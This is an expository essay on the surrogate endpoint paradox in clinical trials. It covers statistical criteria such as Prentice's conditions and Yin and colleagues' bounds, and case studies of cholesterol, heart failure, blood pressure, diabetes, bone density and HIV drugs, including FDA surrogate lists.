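VanderWeele gave an example with no confounding and no direct effect. The surrogate has three levels, 0, 1 and 2. The mean outcome is 0 at level 0, 0.1 at level 1 and 1 at level 2, for both treated and untreated people. The treatment moves 50 per cent of the population from level 0 to level 1, moves 20 per cent from level 2 to level 1, and leaves the other 30 per cent at the same level.

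Change in the mean surrogate: 0.5 × (1 − 0) + 0.2 × (1 − 2) = 0.3

Change in the mean outcome: 0.5 × (0.1 − 0) + 0.2 × (0.1 − 1) = −0.13

If the outcome is survival, out of 1,000 people the treatment saves 50 of the 500 whose surrogate rises and kills 180 of the 200 whose surrogate falls. The surrogate improves on average and people with higher readings survive more often, but 130 more people die than would have without the treatment.

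| Criterion | Result in the example |
|---|---|
| Prentice's conditions | Met: the outcome at each level is the same in both arms, and it differs between levels |
| Proportion explained | β = −0.13 and β_S = 0, so PE = 100 per cent |
| Proportion mediated | −0.13 / −0.13 = 100 per cent |
| Principal surrogate | Met: the effect is 0 where the reading stays the same, and +0.1 or −0.9 where it changes |
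| Strong surrogate | Met: there is no direct effect |

(For the proportion explained, the analyst has to treat the three levels as separate categories. A straight line through them would fit badly.)

The proportions of 100 per cent are correct, because all of the treatment's effect passes through the surrogate, and that effect is harmful. Prentice's definition also works as he intended, since the treatment affects both the surrogate and the outcome. His extra restriction excludes changes that cancel exactly, but here the harm from the downward moves is more than three times the benefit from the upward ones.

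The example needs a surrogate with three levels. If a surrogate has only two values and meets Prentice's main condition, the treatment's effect on the outcome equals its effect on the chance of a good reading times the difference in outcome between good and bad readings. If the treatment makes good readings more likely and good readings go with better outcomes, both factors are positive, so the treatment improves the outcome. With three levels, a treatment can move many people up a step that makes little difference to the outcome and a few people down a step that makes a large difference, so that the average reading improves while the average outcome gets worse.

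### Changing the numbers on the scale

If the researchers had labelled the three levels 0, 1 and 10, the order, the patients and the drug would be the same. But the mean surrogate would change by 0.5 × 1 + 0.2 × (1 − 10) = −1.3, so it would get worse and there would be no reversal.

The new labels work because each is ten times the mean outcome at its level, so the average surrogate has to move in the same direction as the average outcome. But to choose such labels, the researchers would need to know how the outcome depends on the surrogate, and that dependence would have to be the same in the next trial.

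Whether a treatment improves a surrogate on average can thus depend on the spacing chosen for the scale. The spacing of a score such as mild, moderate and severe is a convention. Blood pressure has physical units, but a 10-point fall from 180 need not be worth the same to a patient as a 10-point fall from 130.

Using ranks instead of averages avoids the spacing problem but does not rule out the reversal. One rank-based measure is the chance that a randomly chosen treated patient has a better reading than a randomly chosen untreated one, counting ties as half. It stays the same however the levels are relabelled, as long as their order is kept. In VanderWeele's example it lies between 57.5 and 68 per cent, depending on which levels the unaffected 30 per cent occupy, so it favours the treatment in every case.

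The problem becomes visible in the whole distribution. The treatment raises the share of people at level 1 or above by 50 percentage points and lowers the share at level 2 by 20. Moving from level 0 to level 1 is worth 0.1, and moving from level 1 to level 2 is worth 0.9, so the change in the mean outcome is

0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × (−0.2) = −0.13

If neither share had fallen, neither term could have been negative, and the surrogate would have improved on average under any labels that preserved the order.

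### Conditions that do suffice

Under this stronger kind of improvement, called distributional monotonicity, the treatment doesn't lower the chance that the surrogate exceeds any given level. Chen and colleagues, and later Ju and Geng, used it to find conditions for a consistent surrogate. These conditions amount to those of VanderWeele's proposition for a treatment with no direct effect.

The requirement has to hold within each group of people who share the same background U. In Chen and colleagues' example, the treatment raises the share of good readings from 31 to 93 per cent overall, so the two-valued surrogate satisfies distributional monotonicity across the whole population. But the treatment lowers the share in the smaller group, so the requirement fails. Yin and colleagues point out that conditions that refer to an unobserved background cannot be tested.

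Gilbert and Hudgens's sufficiency condition can also lead to a consistent surrogate, but only in a stricter form. The original requires only that the outcome differ when the surrogate changes by more than a threshold C. A one-sided version would require the outcome to improve whenever the surrogate does. That is still too weak, because VanderWeele's example meets it: everyone whose reading rises does better on average, and everyone whose reading falls does worse. The one-sided version is enough if we also assume that the treatment lowers nobody's reading and set C to zero. The treatment's average effect is then zero in strata where the reading stays the same and positive in all the others.

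The assumption that the drug lowers nobody's marker level is natural for some markers. Wolfson and Henn mention a chemical that the body produces only when it breaks down the drug. Everyone's level is zero without the drug, so the drug can't lower it. Even then, nobody knows which placebo patients would have had high levels on the drug, so a trial can't estimate the drug's effect at each level without further assumptions.

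For most markers, researchers can refute the assumption but never confirm it. Wolfson and Henn give the example of low-dose vitamin D and depression. If the vitamin never causes an episode of depression in anyone, the treated arm should have no more episodes than the placebo arm, apart from chance, so a trial that found more would count against the assumption. Finding fewer would not confirm it, because the vitamin could still help many people and harm some. In VanderWeele's example the check would refute the assumption, because a drug that lowered nobody's reading could not reduce the share at level 2.

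Recent work based on ranks avoids both the unobserved background and the unobservable pairs. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* lists three conditions that compare whole arms:

- Within each arm, patients with higher surrogate values are more likely to have an outcome above any given level.
- The treatment does not lower the chance that the surrogate exceeds any given level.
- Among patients with the same surrogate value, treated patients are at least as likely as untreated ones to have an outcome above any given level.

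If a random treated patient is then more likely than not to have a better reading than a random untreated one, the treated patient is also more likely than not to have a better outcome. Wang and Taylor introduced conditions of this kind in 2002, and *Efficient Testing Using Surrogate Information* (2025) states them for average outcomes. These conditions are enough to rule out the reversal without reference to U because, as noted earlier, the two-step argument also works for whole arms.

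VanderWeele's three-level example violates the condition on surrogate levels, because the share at level 2 falls. Chen and colleagues' example violates the condition on patients with equal readings, as the figures of 97 and 10 per cent show.

The conditions differ in the data that a researcher needs to check them:

| Condition | What a check requires |
|---|---|
| The treatment lowers the chance of exceeding no surrogate level, across the whole arm | Surrogate readings from the new trial |
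| Higher readings go with better outcomes in each arm | Outcome data, so an earlier trial |
| Treated patients do no worse than untreated ones with equal readings | Outcome data from both arms of an earlier trial |
| The same conditions within every background group | Data on every common cause of surrogate and outcome |
| The treatment lowers nobody's reading | No data can confirm it, but some can refute it |

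The condition in the top row is the only one that can be checked in a new trial that measures just the surrogate. The check needs no extra measurements and would have exposed the problem in VanderWeele's example, but not in Chen and colleagues' example.

### A bound that needs no assumption about the background

Yin and colleagues worked out how harmful a treatment could be given what researchers can observe, without assuming anything about U. Their main result covers strong surrogates when the surrogate and the outcome are each either good (1) or bad (0). It uses the surrogate and outcome of untreated patients from an earlier study, the surrogate readings of treated patients from the new trial, and γ, the average causal effect of a good surrogate on the chance of a good outcome. The estimate of γ has to come from another source.

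Chen and colleagues' example shows how the bound works. There γ is 0.301.

1. Without treatment, 67.2 per cent of people have a bad reading and a good outcome. So if somebody gave everyone a bad reading, at least 67.2 per cent would have a good outcome. Giving everyone a good reading instead would add 30.1 points, for a total of at least 97.3 per cent.
2. The treatment leaves 7 per cent of people with a bad reading. Even if all of them lost a good outcome as a result, at least 90.3 per cent of treated people would still have one.
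3. Without treatment, 97.4 per cent of people have a good outcome. The treatment therefore lowers the share by at most 7.1 points.

The true effect in the example is a loss of 4.9 points, which lies within the bound. In general, the argument rules out harm when

γ > P(S = 0 | treated) + P(S = 1 and Y = 1 | untreated)

In the example the right-hand side is 0.070 + 0.302 = 0.372. Since γ is only 0.301, the data don't exclude a reversal. A positive γ is not enough, however certain its sign. (Yin and colleagues give a second threshold and let γ pass if it exceeds either, but the data on untreated patients already limit γ to a value no higher than the second one.)

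That limit also shows how hard the test is to pass. An untreated person can add to γ only if their reading and outcome are both good or both bad, so γ cannot exceed the share of such people. It follows that a surrogate can pass only if the share of treated people with a bad reading is smaller than the share of untreated people with both a bad reading and a bad outcome. In Chen and colleagues' example those shares are 7 and 2 per cent, so no γ consistent with the data would have been large enough. When bad outcomes are rare, the surrogate can pass only if the treatment eliminates nearly all the bad readings.

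Some surrogates pass. In another of Yin and colleagues' invented examples, γ is 0.575 and the threshold is 0.486, so the treatment is guaranteed to raise the share of good outcomes by at least 8.9 percentage points. The actual increase is 27.3 points.

Yin and colleagues also prove that no test using the same information can do better. They describe two populations with the same data on untreated patients, the same γ of 0.20 and the same rise in good readings, from 60 to 70 per cent. The treatment raises the share of good outcomes by 14 points in one population and lowers it by 10 in the other. A researcher with only these data couldn't tell which population the patients came from. Yin and colleagues therefore call their condition "almost necessary". When the condition fails, the treatment may not cause a reversal in the population being studied, but it does in at least one population that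 fits the data.

### Are these conditions too strict to use?

Blood pressure fails the test by a wide margin. Yin and colleagues applied their bound to ACCORD, a trial that assigned 4,733 people with type 2 diabetes to a systolic pressure target of under 120 or under 140. The surrogate was whether a person's blood pressure after one year was below the usual threshold for hypertension, and the outcome was survival for ten years. The data for the standard treatment came from an earlier British study. Yin and colleagues set γ at 0.0135, based on a worldwide estimate that high blood pressure accounts for 13.5 per cent of deaths and an assumed death rate of 10 per cent.

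Given these figures, the intensive treatment could have lowered ten-year survival by as much as 33 percentage points or raised it by as much as 16.5. To exclude harm, γ would have to exceed 0.688, about 50 times the estimate. If the treatment may also have a direct effect, the threshold is 0.927, which Yin and colleagues consider impossible for a disease that isn't a pandemic. They recommend that trials of blood pressure drugs also record long-term deaths, but doing so gives up most of the savings that a surrogate offers. And because the test rejects blood pressure, one of medicine's most familiar surrogates, it will be of little help in choosing between others.

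They would presumably reply that the data are at fault, since no sharper test exists. That is partly true, but the range is so wide because it allows for every conceivable U, including ones that would make a modest fall in blood pressure kill a third of patients. Ma and colleagues concede that their own assumption-free bounds for harm to individuals may also be too wide to exclude the paradox. The bound for ACCORD is better read as a measure of how much confidence in blood pressure as a surrogate depends on medical knowledge from outside these data.

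One way to use that knowledge is to ask whether each of VanderWeele's three causes might be present. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* says researchers can be more confident in the surrogate if the answer to each is "probably not", but calls this assessment subjective. Expert judgement alone proved wrong in CAST. The paper also mentions criteria by Wu and colleagues that researchers can check with ordinary statistical software. These require less judgement, but they apply only if the data follow one of several common regression models.

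*Efficient Testing Using Surrogate Information* requires the conditions to hold only among patients whose characteristics make the surrogate a strong one. Researchers must still assume that the treatment does not harm the remaining patients.

The conditions are also sufficient but not necessary, so a violation is hard to interpret. A drug with a mild side effect can violate the condition on patients with equal surrogate readings even if its benefit through the surrogate is many times larger. Hsiao and Parast (2026), in *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience*, ask whether a surrogate is invalid if one condition fails, and find little practical guidance. Rejecting every surrogate that fails a condition would delay some effective drugs. The leukaemia drug imatinib first reached patients based on blood counts and other surrogate responses, and later studies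 confirmed that it prolonged survival.

Hsiao and Parast's deeper criticism is that it is "arguably, irrelevant" whether the conditions held in the trial that validated the surrogate. That trial measured the outcome, so everyone already knows whether the treatment helped or harmed its patients. The conditions matter in the next trial, which will measure only the surrogate. *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* makes the similar point that the surrogate and the outcome are unlikely to be related in exactly the same way in both trials.

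This applies even to a surrogate that passes every test in this section. Hsiao and Parast, following earlier work that Shafie Khorassani and colleagues extended, propose instead to estimate the probability of a reversal in the new trial from several completed trials. The estimate doesn't guarantee that there will be no reversal, but researchers can weigh it against the drawbacks of waiting for the outcome.

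Prentice saw much of this difficulty in 1989. He was "somewhat pessimistic" about surrogates in his strict sense, because the surrogate would need precisely the same relationship to the outcome under every treatment being compared. He cited a large American trial in which the intervention improved blood pressure, smoking habits and cholesterol, but the expected difference in deaths from heart disease did not appear. But he thought evidence for a surrogate might extend from the treatments in one trial to a broader, related set. For example, if advanced breast cancer proved a good surrogate for comparing one standard screening programme with no screening, it might also serve for other mammography programmes.

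## Why can a surrogate hold for one drug class and fail for another?

Prentice expected evidence for a surrogate to extend only to related treatments because a treatment can affect the outcome in two ways. It can act through the link from the surrogate to the outcome, which belongs mainly to the disease. High blood pressure damages the arteries of the brain, whichever pill later lowers it. The treatment can also have a direct effect, which belongs to the drug. In the simplest case, where both are the same for everyone,

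effect on outcome = (link × effect on surrogate) + direct effect

Suppose a one-point change in the surrogate changes the outcome by 2 points, and ten drugs of one class all fit that ratio because their direct effects on the outcome are close to zero. Researchers then know how the surrogate affects the outcome, and they know that these ten drugs have little effect on it by any other route. A drug from a new class may change the surrogate just as much, and the link between surrogate and outcome may be the same, but nobody has measured the new drug's direct effect. An eleventh trial of the old class would make the estimate of the link more precise but would provide no information about that direct effect.

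Drugs of the same class act on the same target in the body, so they share whatever good or harm comes from acting on that target. Evidence therefore carries over better within a class than between classes. It may still fail to carry over between two drugs of the same class, because they can differ chemically and have different side effects.

Lists of failed surrogates often mix the surrogate paradox, in which the surrogate improves but the outcome gets worse, with cases in which the surrogate improves but the outcome doesn't detectably change.

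### Fleming and DeMets's four diagrams

In the 1996 paper that warned against treating correlates as surrogates, Fleming and DeMets drew four causal diagrams of how a surrogate can fail:

1. The disease causes both the surrogate and the outcome, but the surrogate doesn't cause the outcome. A drug can change the surrogate and leave the outcome as it was.
2. The disease leads to the outcome by several routes, and the drug blocks only the route that runs through the surrogate. Patients gain less than the surrogate suggests.
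3. The drug blocks a route that bypasses the surrogate. Patients benefit, but the surrogate hardly moves.
4. The drug affects the outcome by mechanisms that have nothing to do with the disease.

A fifth diagram shows the ideal case, in which the surrogate lies on the only route from disease to outcome and the drug's whole effect passes through it.

Only the mechanism in the fourth diagram can, by itself, make the outcome worse when the surrogate improves. VanderWeele later called this an opposing direct effect. In the first two diagrams, patients benefit less than expected or not at all, and in the third, researchers reject a useful drug. For example, a 1999 American trial gave gemfibrozil or a placebo to 2,531 men with heart disease. Gemfibrozil did not lower their LDL cholesterol, the kind that builds up in artery walls, yet 17.3 per cent of the men on it had a heart attack or died of heart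 disease, compared with 21.7 per cent on placebo. The diagrams don't distinguish one patient from another, so none of them shows a failure of transitivity.

Whether the first diagram applies depends on the disease, so if a surrogate works for one drug class, that is some evidence that the diagram doesn't apply to any other class either. Researchers can learn almost nothing from that success about whether the fourth diagram applies to the next class, because that depends on the drug.

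### Cholesterol

LDL cholesterol has been tested in more large trials than almost any other surrogate, with drugs that lower it in different ways. Statins make the liver produce less cholesterol, and its cells respond by making more receptors that pull LDL out of the blood. Ezetimibe blocks the absorption of cholesterol in the gut, which also leads the liver to make more receptors. PCSK9 inhibitors stop a protein from destroying the receptors. All three classes therefore ultimately lower LDL by increasing the number of these receptors.

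Other drugs lower cholesterol differently. Fibrates, which include gemfibrozil, change how the body handles fats. Oestrogen affects the liver and much else. Torcetrapib blocks CETP, a protein that moves cholesterol between particles in the blood. This lowers LDL and raises HDL, the so-called good cholesterol.

The table shows one large trial for each: the Scandinavian Simvastatin Survival Study for statins, IMPROVE-IT for ezetimibe, FOURIER for the PCSK9 inhibitor evolocumab, a World Health Organization trial of the fibrate clofibrate, the Women's Health Initiative for oestrogen plus progestin, and ILLUMINATE for torcetrapib. IMPROVE-IT and ILLUMINATE tested the new drug as an addition to a statin, as did FOURIER for nearly all its patients.

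| Drug | People in the trial | Effect on cholesterol | Effect on outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simvastatin | 4,444 | LDL down 35% | Deaths 8% against 12% | Held |
| Ezetimibe | 18,144 | LDL 54 against 70 mg/dL | Heart attacks, strokes and similar events 32.7% against 34.7% | Held |
| Evolocumab | 27,564 | LDL down 59% | Similar events 9.8% against 11.3% | Held |
| Clofibrate | About 10,600 | Total cholesterol down 9% | About 20% fewer coronary events, 25% more deaths | Reversal for deaths |
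| Oestrogen and progestin | 16,608 | LDL down about 13% | 29% more coronary events | Reversal |
| Torcetrapib | 15,067 | LDL down 25%, HDL up 72% | 25% more cardiovascular events, 58% more deaths | Reversal |

The effects of the first three drugs are similar in size as well as direction. In 2016 Silverman and colleagues pooled 49 trials of cholesterol treatments. For each 1 mmol/L (about 39 mg/dL) fall in LDL, statins cut the risk of major vascular events by 23 per cent. Other treatments that act mainly through the LDL receptor, including ezetimibe, diet and a type of bowel surgery, cut it by 25 per cent. This is about as good as evidence across classes gets, but it concerns heart attacks and strokes. Neither ezetimibe nor evolocumab detectably reduced deaths in its trial.

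Clofibrate lowered cholesterol and, as expected, men taking it had fewer heart attacks. The extra deaths came from other causes, including diseases of the liver, gallbladder and bowel. Cholesterol was therefore a fair surrogate for heart attacks in these men but a misleading one for survival. A newer fibrate, pemafibrate, did not produce the expected benefit. In a trial of 10,497 people with diabetes, it lowered triglycerides, another blood fat, by 26 per cent, but people taking it had as many cardiovascular events as those on placebo.

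Oestrogen promotes blood clotting, so it could plausibly cause heart attacks regardless of its effect on cholesterol. In the Women's Health Initiative, women on hormones had about twice as many clots in the lungs as women on placebo. An earlier trial, in 2,763 women who already had heart disease, found no coronary benefit even though LDL fell by 11 per cent and HDL rose by 10 per cent. In that trial, 172 women on hormones and 176 on placebo had a heart attack or died of heart disease. *Surrogate Biomarkers in Gene Therapy for Orphan Diseases*, a 2025 review, cites hormone therapy as having raised both heart attacks and mortality. In the Women's Health Initiative, however, coronary events rose but about the same share of women died in each arm.

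Torcetrapib gives a rough idea of how large a direct effect can be. Patients in ILLUMINATE started with an LDL of about 80 mg/dL, so a fall of 25 per cent was about 0.5 mmol/L. At the statin rate, that should have prevented about 12 per cent of cardiovascular events. The trial found 25 per cent more. Everything else the drug did must then have multiplied the risk by 1.25/0.88, or about 1.4. (This assumes that a given fall in LDL is worth as much when a CETP inhibitor produces it, which some researchers doubt.)

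Torcetrapib also raised systolic blood pressure by 5.4 points on average. It lowered blood potassium and raised aldosterone, an adrenal hormone that makes the body retain salt. The drug raises blood pressure even in mice, which have no CETP, so this effect does not come from blocking CETP. A rise of 5 points would explain only part of the gap. In a later analysis of the trial, patients on the drug whose potassium fell most were more likely to die, but no one has shown that aldosterone caused the deaths.

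Later CETP inhibitors do not raise aldosterone as torcetrapib did. Evacetrapib lowered LDL by 31 per cent and more than doubled HDL in a trial of 12,092 people, but had no effect on cardiovascular events. Anacetrapib reduced major coronary events from 11.8 to 10.8 per cent in a trial of 30,449 people that lasted about four years. Drugs in one class have therefore caused harm, had no effect and produced a modest benefit. Class is only an approximate guide to a drug's direct effects, and the anacetrapib results alone would not have warned anyone about torcetrapib.

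### Heart function

In heart failure, the heart pumps too little blood. Milrinone makes the heart muscle contract more strongly and widens blood vessels, which improves patients' circulation within hours. In the PROMISE trial, 1,088 people with severe chronic heart failure took milrinone tablets or a placebo alongside their usual drugs. The investigators stopped the trial early. After a median of about six months, roughly 29 per cent of patients on milrinone had died, against roughly 23 per cent on placebo, a relative increase of more than a quarter.

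Flosequinan also widened blood vessels and strengthened the heartbeat. The FDA approved it in 1992 because patients taking it could exercise for longer. A trial in 2,354 patients then found a death rate about 39 per cent higher than on placebo, and the manufacturer withdrew the drug in 1993. Exercise time was a true outcome for daily functioning, because being able to walk further matters to patients in itself, but it was a misleading surrogate for survival.

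Two other drug classes lengthen life in heart failure. ACE inhibitors also widen blood vessels, but by blocking a hormone system that damages the heart over time. In a trial of 253 very ill patients, 26 per cent of those on the ACE inhibitor enalapril died within six months, compared with 44 per cent on placebo. Beta-blockers at first make the heart pump less strongly, so doctors long avoided them in heart failure. In a trial of 3,991 patients, 145 on the beta-blocker metoprolol died, compared with 217 on placebo.

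Over the first few days, then, ranking these drugs by their effect on pumping strength puts them in almost the reverse order of their effect on survival. The ranking improves over months because beta-blockers eventually increase the share of blood that the heart ejects with each beat. Kramer and colleagues compared 25 heart failure treatments in 2010 and found a correlation of about −0.5 between their effects on that share and their effects on deaths. The correlation is in the expected direction, but it leaves about three quarters of the variation in the effects on deaths unexplained.

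### Blood pressure

Blood pressure comes closer to the ideal diagram than the heart's pumping strength does, at least for strokes. Law, Morris and Wald (2009) pooled 147 trials with 464,000 people and found that, for a given fall in pressure, the main classes of blood pressure drug prevented heart disease and strokes to a similar degree. A fall of 10 points systolic and 5 diastolic cut strokes by about 41 per cent and coronary events by about 22 per cent. The two exceptions they reported were that beta-blockers gave extra protection shortly after a heart attack and that calcium channel blockers prevented slightly more strokes than the fall in pressure predicted.

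Two trials that compared active drugs found larger differences. In one, with 9,193 patients, losartan and atenolol lowered blood pressure almost equally, but patients on losartan had 25 per cent fewer strokes. In the American ALLHAT trial, people on doxazosin developed heart failure about twice as often as people on the diuretic chlorthalidone. Their systolic pressure was only 2 or 3 points higher, too little to account for the extra heart failure. The two drugs had about the same effect on heart attacks.

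The doxazosin result may not be a reversal, because ALLHAT had no placebo group. Doxazosin may have prevented some heart failure, but less than the diuretic chlorthalidone did. Diuretics remove fluid, and excess fluid is a large part of what doctors diagnose as heart failure, so the difference may come from a favourable direct effect of chlorthalidone. The practical lesson is that two drugs with equal effects on blood pressure can have unequal effects on a patient's health, and which drug looks worse depends on the outcome measured.

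### Blood sugar

Doctors judge diabetes treatment by HbA1c, the share of haemoglobin with sugar attached, which reflects average blood sugar over two or three months. High readings are associated with damage to the eyes, kidneys and nerves, and with heart disease. In a British trial of 3,867 people with newly diagnosed type 2 diabetes, intensive treatment reduced complications in small blood vessels by 25 per cent. HbA1c has been a fairly good surrogate for those complications, but a much worse one for heart disease and death.

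Rosiglitazone is the best-known failure. *Why clinical trial outcomes fail to translate into benefits for patients* recounts that it lowered blood sugar effectively in a well-conducted trial but later left the European market. In 2007 Nissen and Wolski pooled 42 trials and found 43 per cent higher odds of a heart attack on the drug. A later trial of 4,447 patients did not confirm a large increase, and the FDA lifted most of its restrictions in 2013. The same trial found twice as much heart failure on rosiglitazone, because the drug tends to make the body retain fluid. Rosiglitazone therefore improved the surrogate while increasing heart failure, but its effect on heart attacks remains unsettled.

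The ACCORD investigators, whose blood pressure results appeared in the previous section, also assigned 10,251 people to intensive or standard control of blood sugar. HbA1c fell to 6.4 per cent in the intensive group and 7.5 per cent in the standard group, but 257 people died in the intensive group and 203 in the standard group. This was another reversal, but it can't be attributed to any one drug because doctors used whatever combination reached the target. The extra deaths may have been due to the drugs, the episodes of dangerously low blood sugar or how quickly blood sugar fell.

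Some newer diabetes drugs improve outcomes more than their effect on blood sugar predicts. Empagliflozin makes the kidneys excrete sugar. In a trial of 7,020 people with diabetes and cardiovascular disease, it lowered HbA1c only slightly, but 5.7 per cent of patients on it died, against 8.3 per cent on placebo. Most of that benefit probably does not come from lowering blood sugar, as in Fleming and DeMets's third diagram.

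Researchers discovered this because the FDA had changed its rules after the rosiglitazone dispute. From 2008, it still let companies use HbA1c to show that a diabetes drug lowers blood sugar, but it also asked them to show that the drug did not raise cardiovascular risk beyond a set margin. In the equation above, this means the FDA accepted the surrogate for one part of the drug's effect and asked for outcome data to limit how harmful the rest could be. Each such trial needs thousands of patients, which cancels much of the saving from using a surrogate.

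### Bone density

Osteoporosis weakens bones, and dense bones break less often, so bone mineral density, which an X-ray scan measures, seems a natural surrogate for fractures. In a four-year trial that Riggs and colleagues published in 1990, 202 women with osteoporosis took calcium with either sodium fluoride or a placebo. Fluoride raised density in the lower spine by 35 per cent. The women on fluoride had 163 new spinal fractures, against 136 on placebo, a difference that could have been due to chance. But they also had 72 fractures elsewhere, against 24 on placebo.

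Accounts of this trial differ. The Institute for Progress' *Proxy Praxis*, which covers how researchers later re-established bone density as a surrogate, describes fluoride as having failed to reduce fractures, while the review of gene therapy markers describes it as having increased them. Both descriptions are defensible, because fluoride did not reduce fractures in the spine and increased them in the rest of the skeleton.

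Fluoride replaces part of the crystal that bone is made of, which leaves the tissue denser but more brittle, as the Institute for Progress explains. This complicates the division between a link that belongs to the disease and a direct effect that belongs to the drug. The prediction from bone density fails whether one calls the brittleness a direct effect or says that the drug altered the link by making each gram of bone less protective against fracture.

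A drug can also distort the measurement. Strontium atoms are heavier than calcium atoms and absorb more X-rays, so bones that have taken up strontium from the drug strontium ranelate look denser on a scan than they are. The drug does reduce spinal fractures, so the higher density readings correctly predicted a benefit, but researchers had to correct them before they could compare the drug with others.

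Other osteoporosis drugs act on the cells that maintain bone. Antiresorptive drugs slow its breakdown, and anabolic drugs stimulate its growth. After fluoride, regulators required osteoporosis drugs to pass trials that counted fractures, starting in the mid-1990s. According to the Institute for Progress, such trials typically need 10,000 to 16,000 participants and often cost more than $500 million. In 2013 a group of academics founded the SABRE project to test whether bone density could replace fractures as the outcome measured in trials, and pooled individual data on more than 150,000 participants in 50 randomised trials.

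*Treatment-related changes in total hip bone mineral density are applicable to trials* (Vilaca, Lui and colleagues, 2025) used 22 placebo-controlled trials to measure how much of the variation in fracture reduction between trials could be explained by the change in hip density. It compared the result for all drugs with the result for antiresorptive drugs alone.

| Outcome and time of density measurement | All drugs | Antiresorptive drugs only |
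|---|---|---|
| Spinal fractures, 24 months | 73% | 78% |
| Spinal fractures, 12 months | 59% | 70% |
| All clinical fractures, 24 months | 71% | 65% |
| All clinical fractures, 12 months | 46% | 51% |

Adding drugs with other mechanisms changed the figures little, and Vilaca and colleagues conclude that bone density predicts protection against fractures regardless of mechanism. Their data do not support so broad a conclusion. Seventeen of the 22 trials tested antiresorptive drugs, three tested drugs that mimic parathyroid hormone, and odanacatib and romosozumab had one trial each. Five trials can hardly change figures that the other 17 dominate. The finding supports density as a surrogate for drugs that work through the cells that remodel bone, but the analysis included no trials of fluoride, the kind of drug that discredited density as a surrogate.

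The Institute for Progress replies that fluoride was an exception because of its mechanism, and that today's rules would stop it before human trials because developers must show in animals that denser bone is also stronger. This is a good answer to the fluoride case, but it doesn't cover harm outside the skeleton, which bone density can't reveal however well it predicts fractures. Odanacatib reduced fractures in a programme with more than 16,000 women, but Merck abandoned it because it raised the risk of stroke. Romosozumab carries a warning about heart risks.

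### How regulators deal with mechanism

Fleming and Powers (2012) argue that a surrogate is valid only in a context of use, meaning a particular disease and class of treatments. They rank endpoints in four levels, from highest to lowest: true outcomes, surrogates validated for a given disease and class, surrogates reasonably likely to predict benefit in that setting, and measures that show only biological activity. The same measurement can therefore rank differently for different drugs. They also warn that researchers tend to choose endpoints mainly for their sensitivity, because a sensitive endpoint makes a trial smaller and more likely to succeed.

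A 2016 US law requires the FDA to publish the surrogates on which it has based drug approvals. The resulting list, the *Table of Surrogate Endpoints That Were the Basis of Drug Approval*, has a column for the drug's mechanism of action. The FDA says in an introductory note that whether it will accept a surrogate depends partly on that mechanism, as well as on the disease, the patients and the treatments already available. A surrogate suitable for one drug development programme may therefore not suit another.

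Some entries have the label "mechanism agnostic" in that column. The FDA uses it where many mechanisms are associated with a surrogate, so that the surrogate is not directly related to one causal pathway. In the current version, 10 of about 115 entries for adults with diseases other than cancer have the label:

- blood pressure in hypertension
- filtering rate or creatinine in chronic kidney disease, and creatinine in a form of kidney failure caused by liver disease
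- kidney volume in polycystic kidney disease
- protein in the urine in diseases of the kidney's filters
- lung capacity in pulmonary fibrosis and in scarring due to systemic sclerosis
- platelet counts in two clotting-cell disorders
- blood counts in some kinds of anaemia and in aplastic anaemia

By contrast, most of the adult cancer entries (15 of 21) have the label. They include tumour shrinkage and progression-free survival, the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies.

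Most of the surrogates in this section lack the label. The column lists "antiviral" for HIV viral load, "lipid-lowering" for LDL cholesterol in adults and "glucose-lowering" for HbA1c. These terms restate the effect on the surrogate rather than describe a mechanism. Torcetrapib, clofibrate and oestrogen are all lipid-lowering in the plain sense, so the cholesterol entry would not have excluded any of them. The bone density entries are more specific and name three classes: bisphosphonates, parathyroid hormone analogues and RANK ligand inhibitors.

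The "mechanism agnostic" label depends on the use as well as the measurement. Blood pressure has the label for treating hypertension, but the column names particular drug types when the aim is to raise blood pressure in patients in shock. Platelet counts have the label for adults, while the entry for children names a single drug class. This pattern suggests that the column mostly records which drugs the agency has approved or expects to approve, so the label should not be read as a finding that the surrogate has been shown to hold across mechanisms. The Federation of American Scientists' *Confirming Hope* notes that the FDA publishes the list without justifying its choices or providing evidence of validation.

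A drug can improve a surrogate and still cause harm. Darbepoetin treats anaemia by stimulating the production of red blood cells, which raises haemoglobin. In a trial of 4,038 people with diabetes, kidney disease and anaemia, 101 patients on the drug had a stroke, compared with 53 on placebo. The drug did reduce transfusions, a benefit that haemoglobin predicts well, but the rise in haemoglobin was misleading as a guide to stroke risk.

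An older version of the FDA's surrogate list gives urine protein in kidney disease as a basis for accelerated approval only, which is provisional and requires later confirmation. The current version also lists it as a basis for traditional approval in adults. The agency sensibly removes a surrogate if confirmatory trials fail to show the expected benefit, so the current list leaves out surrogates that failed this way.

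On 19 December 2025 the FDA (2025) qualified the percentage change in total hip bone density over 24 months as a validated surrogate for drugs for postmenopausal women with osteoporosis who are at risk of fracture. It is the only surrogate to have completed the agency's qualification programme. The announcement specifies the scan, the bone, the period and the patients, but does not limit the drug's mechanism. Read literally, it would cover a new drug that worked like fluoride, though reviewers could still refuse such a drug on other grounds. The current list, however, still has new spinal fractures as the endpoint for postmenopausal women, and accepts density only for men and for people with osteoporosis caused by steroid treatment.

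### Surrogates that held, and the bias in lists of failures

The amount of HIV in the blood, or viral load, has been a reliable surrogate for drugs that attack the virus at different points. The early drugs blocked the enzyme that copies the virus's genetic material, and the protease inhibitors that came next block a later step. When researchers added the protease inhibitor indinavir to two older drugs in a trial of 1,156 patients, viral load fell further, and 6 per cent of patients developed AIDS or died, compared with 11 per cent on the older drugs alone. The evidence for later classes is less direct, because so few treated patients still died that trials could rarely measure an effect on deaths.

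In people with HIV, a rise in CD4 immune cells after antiviral treatment goes with longer survival. Interleukin-2, a substance that makes CD4 cells multiply, also raised the count but did not prolong life. In a trial of 4,111 people already taking antiviral drugs, those who also received interleukin-2 had on average 160 more CD4 cells per cubic millimetre over about seven years, but just as many serious infections and deaths. Interleukin-2 gave no benefit because it raised the surrogate instead of treating the virus, and the extra cells apparently did not function as well as those that antiviral drugs preserve.

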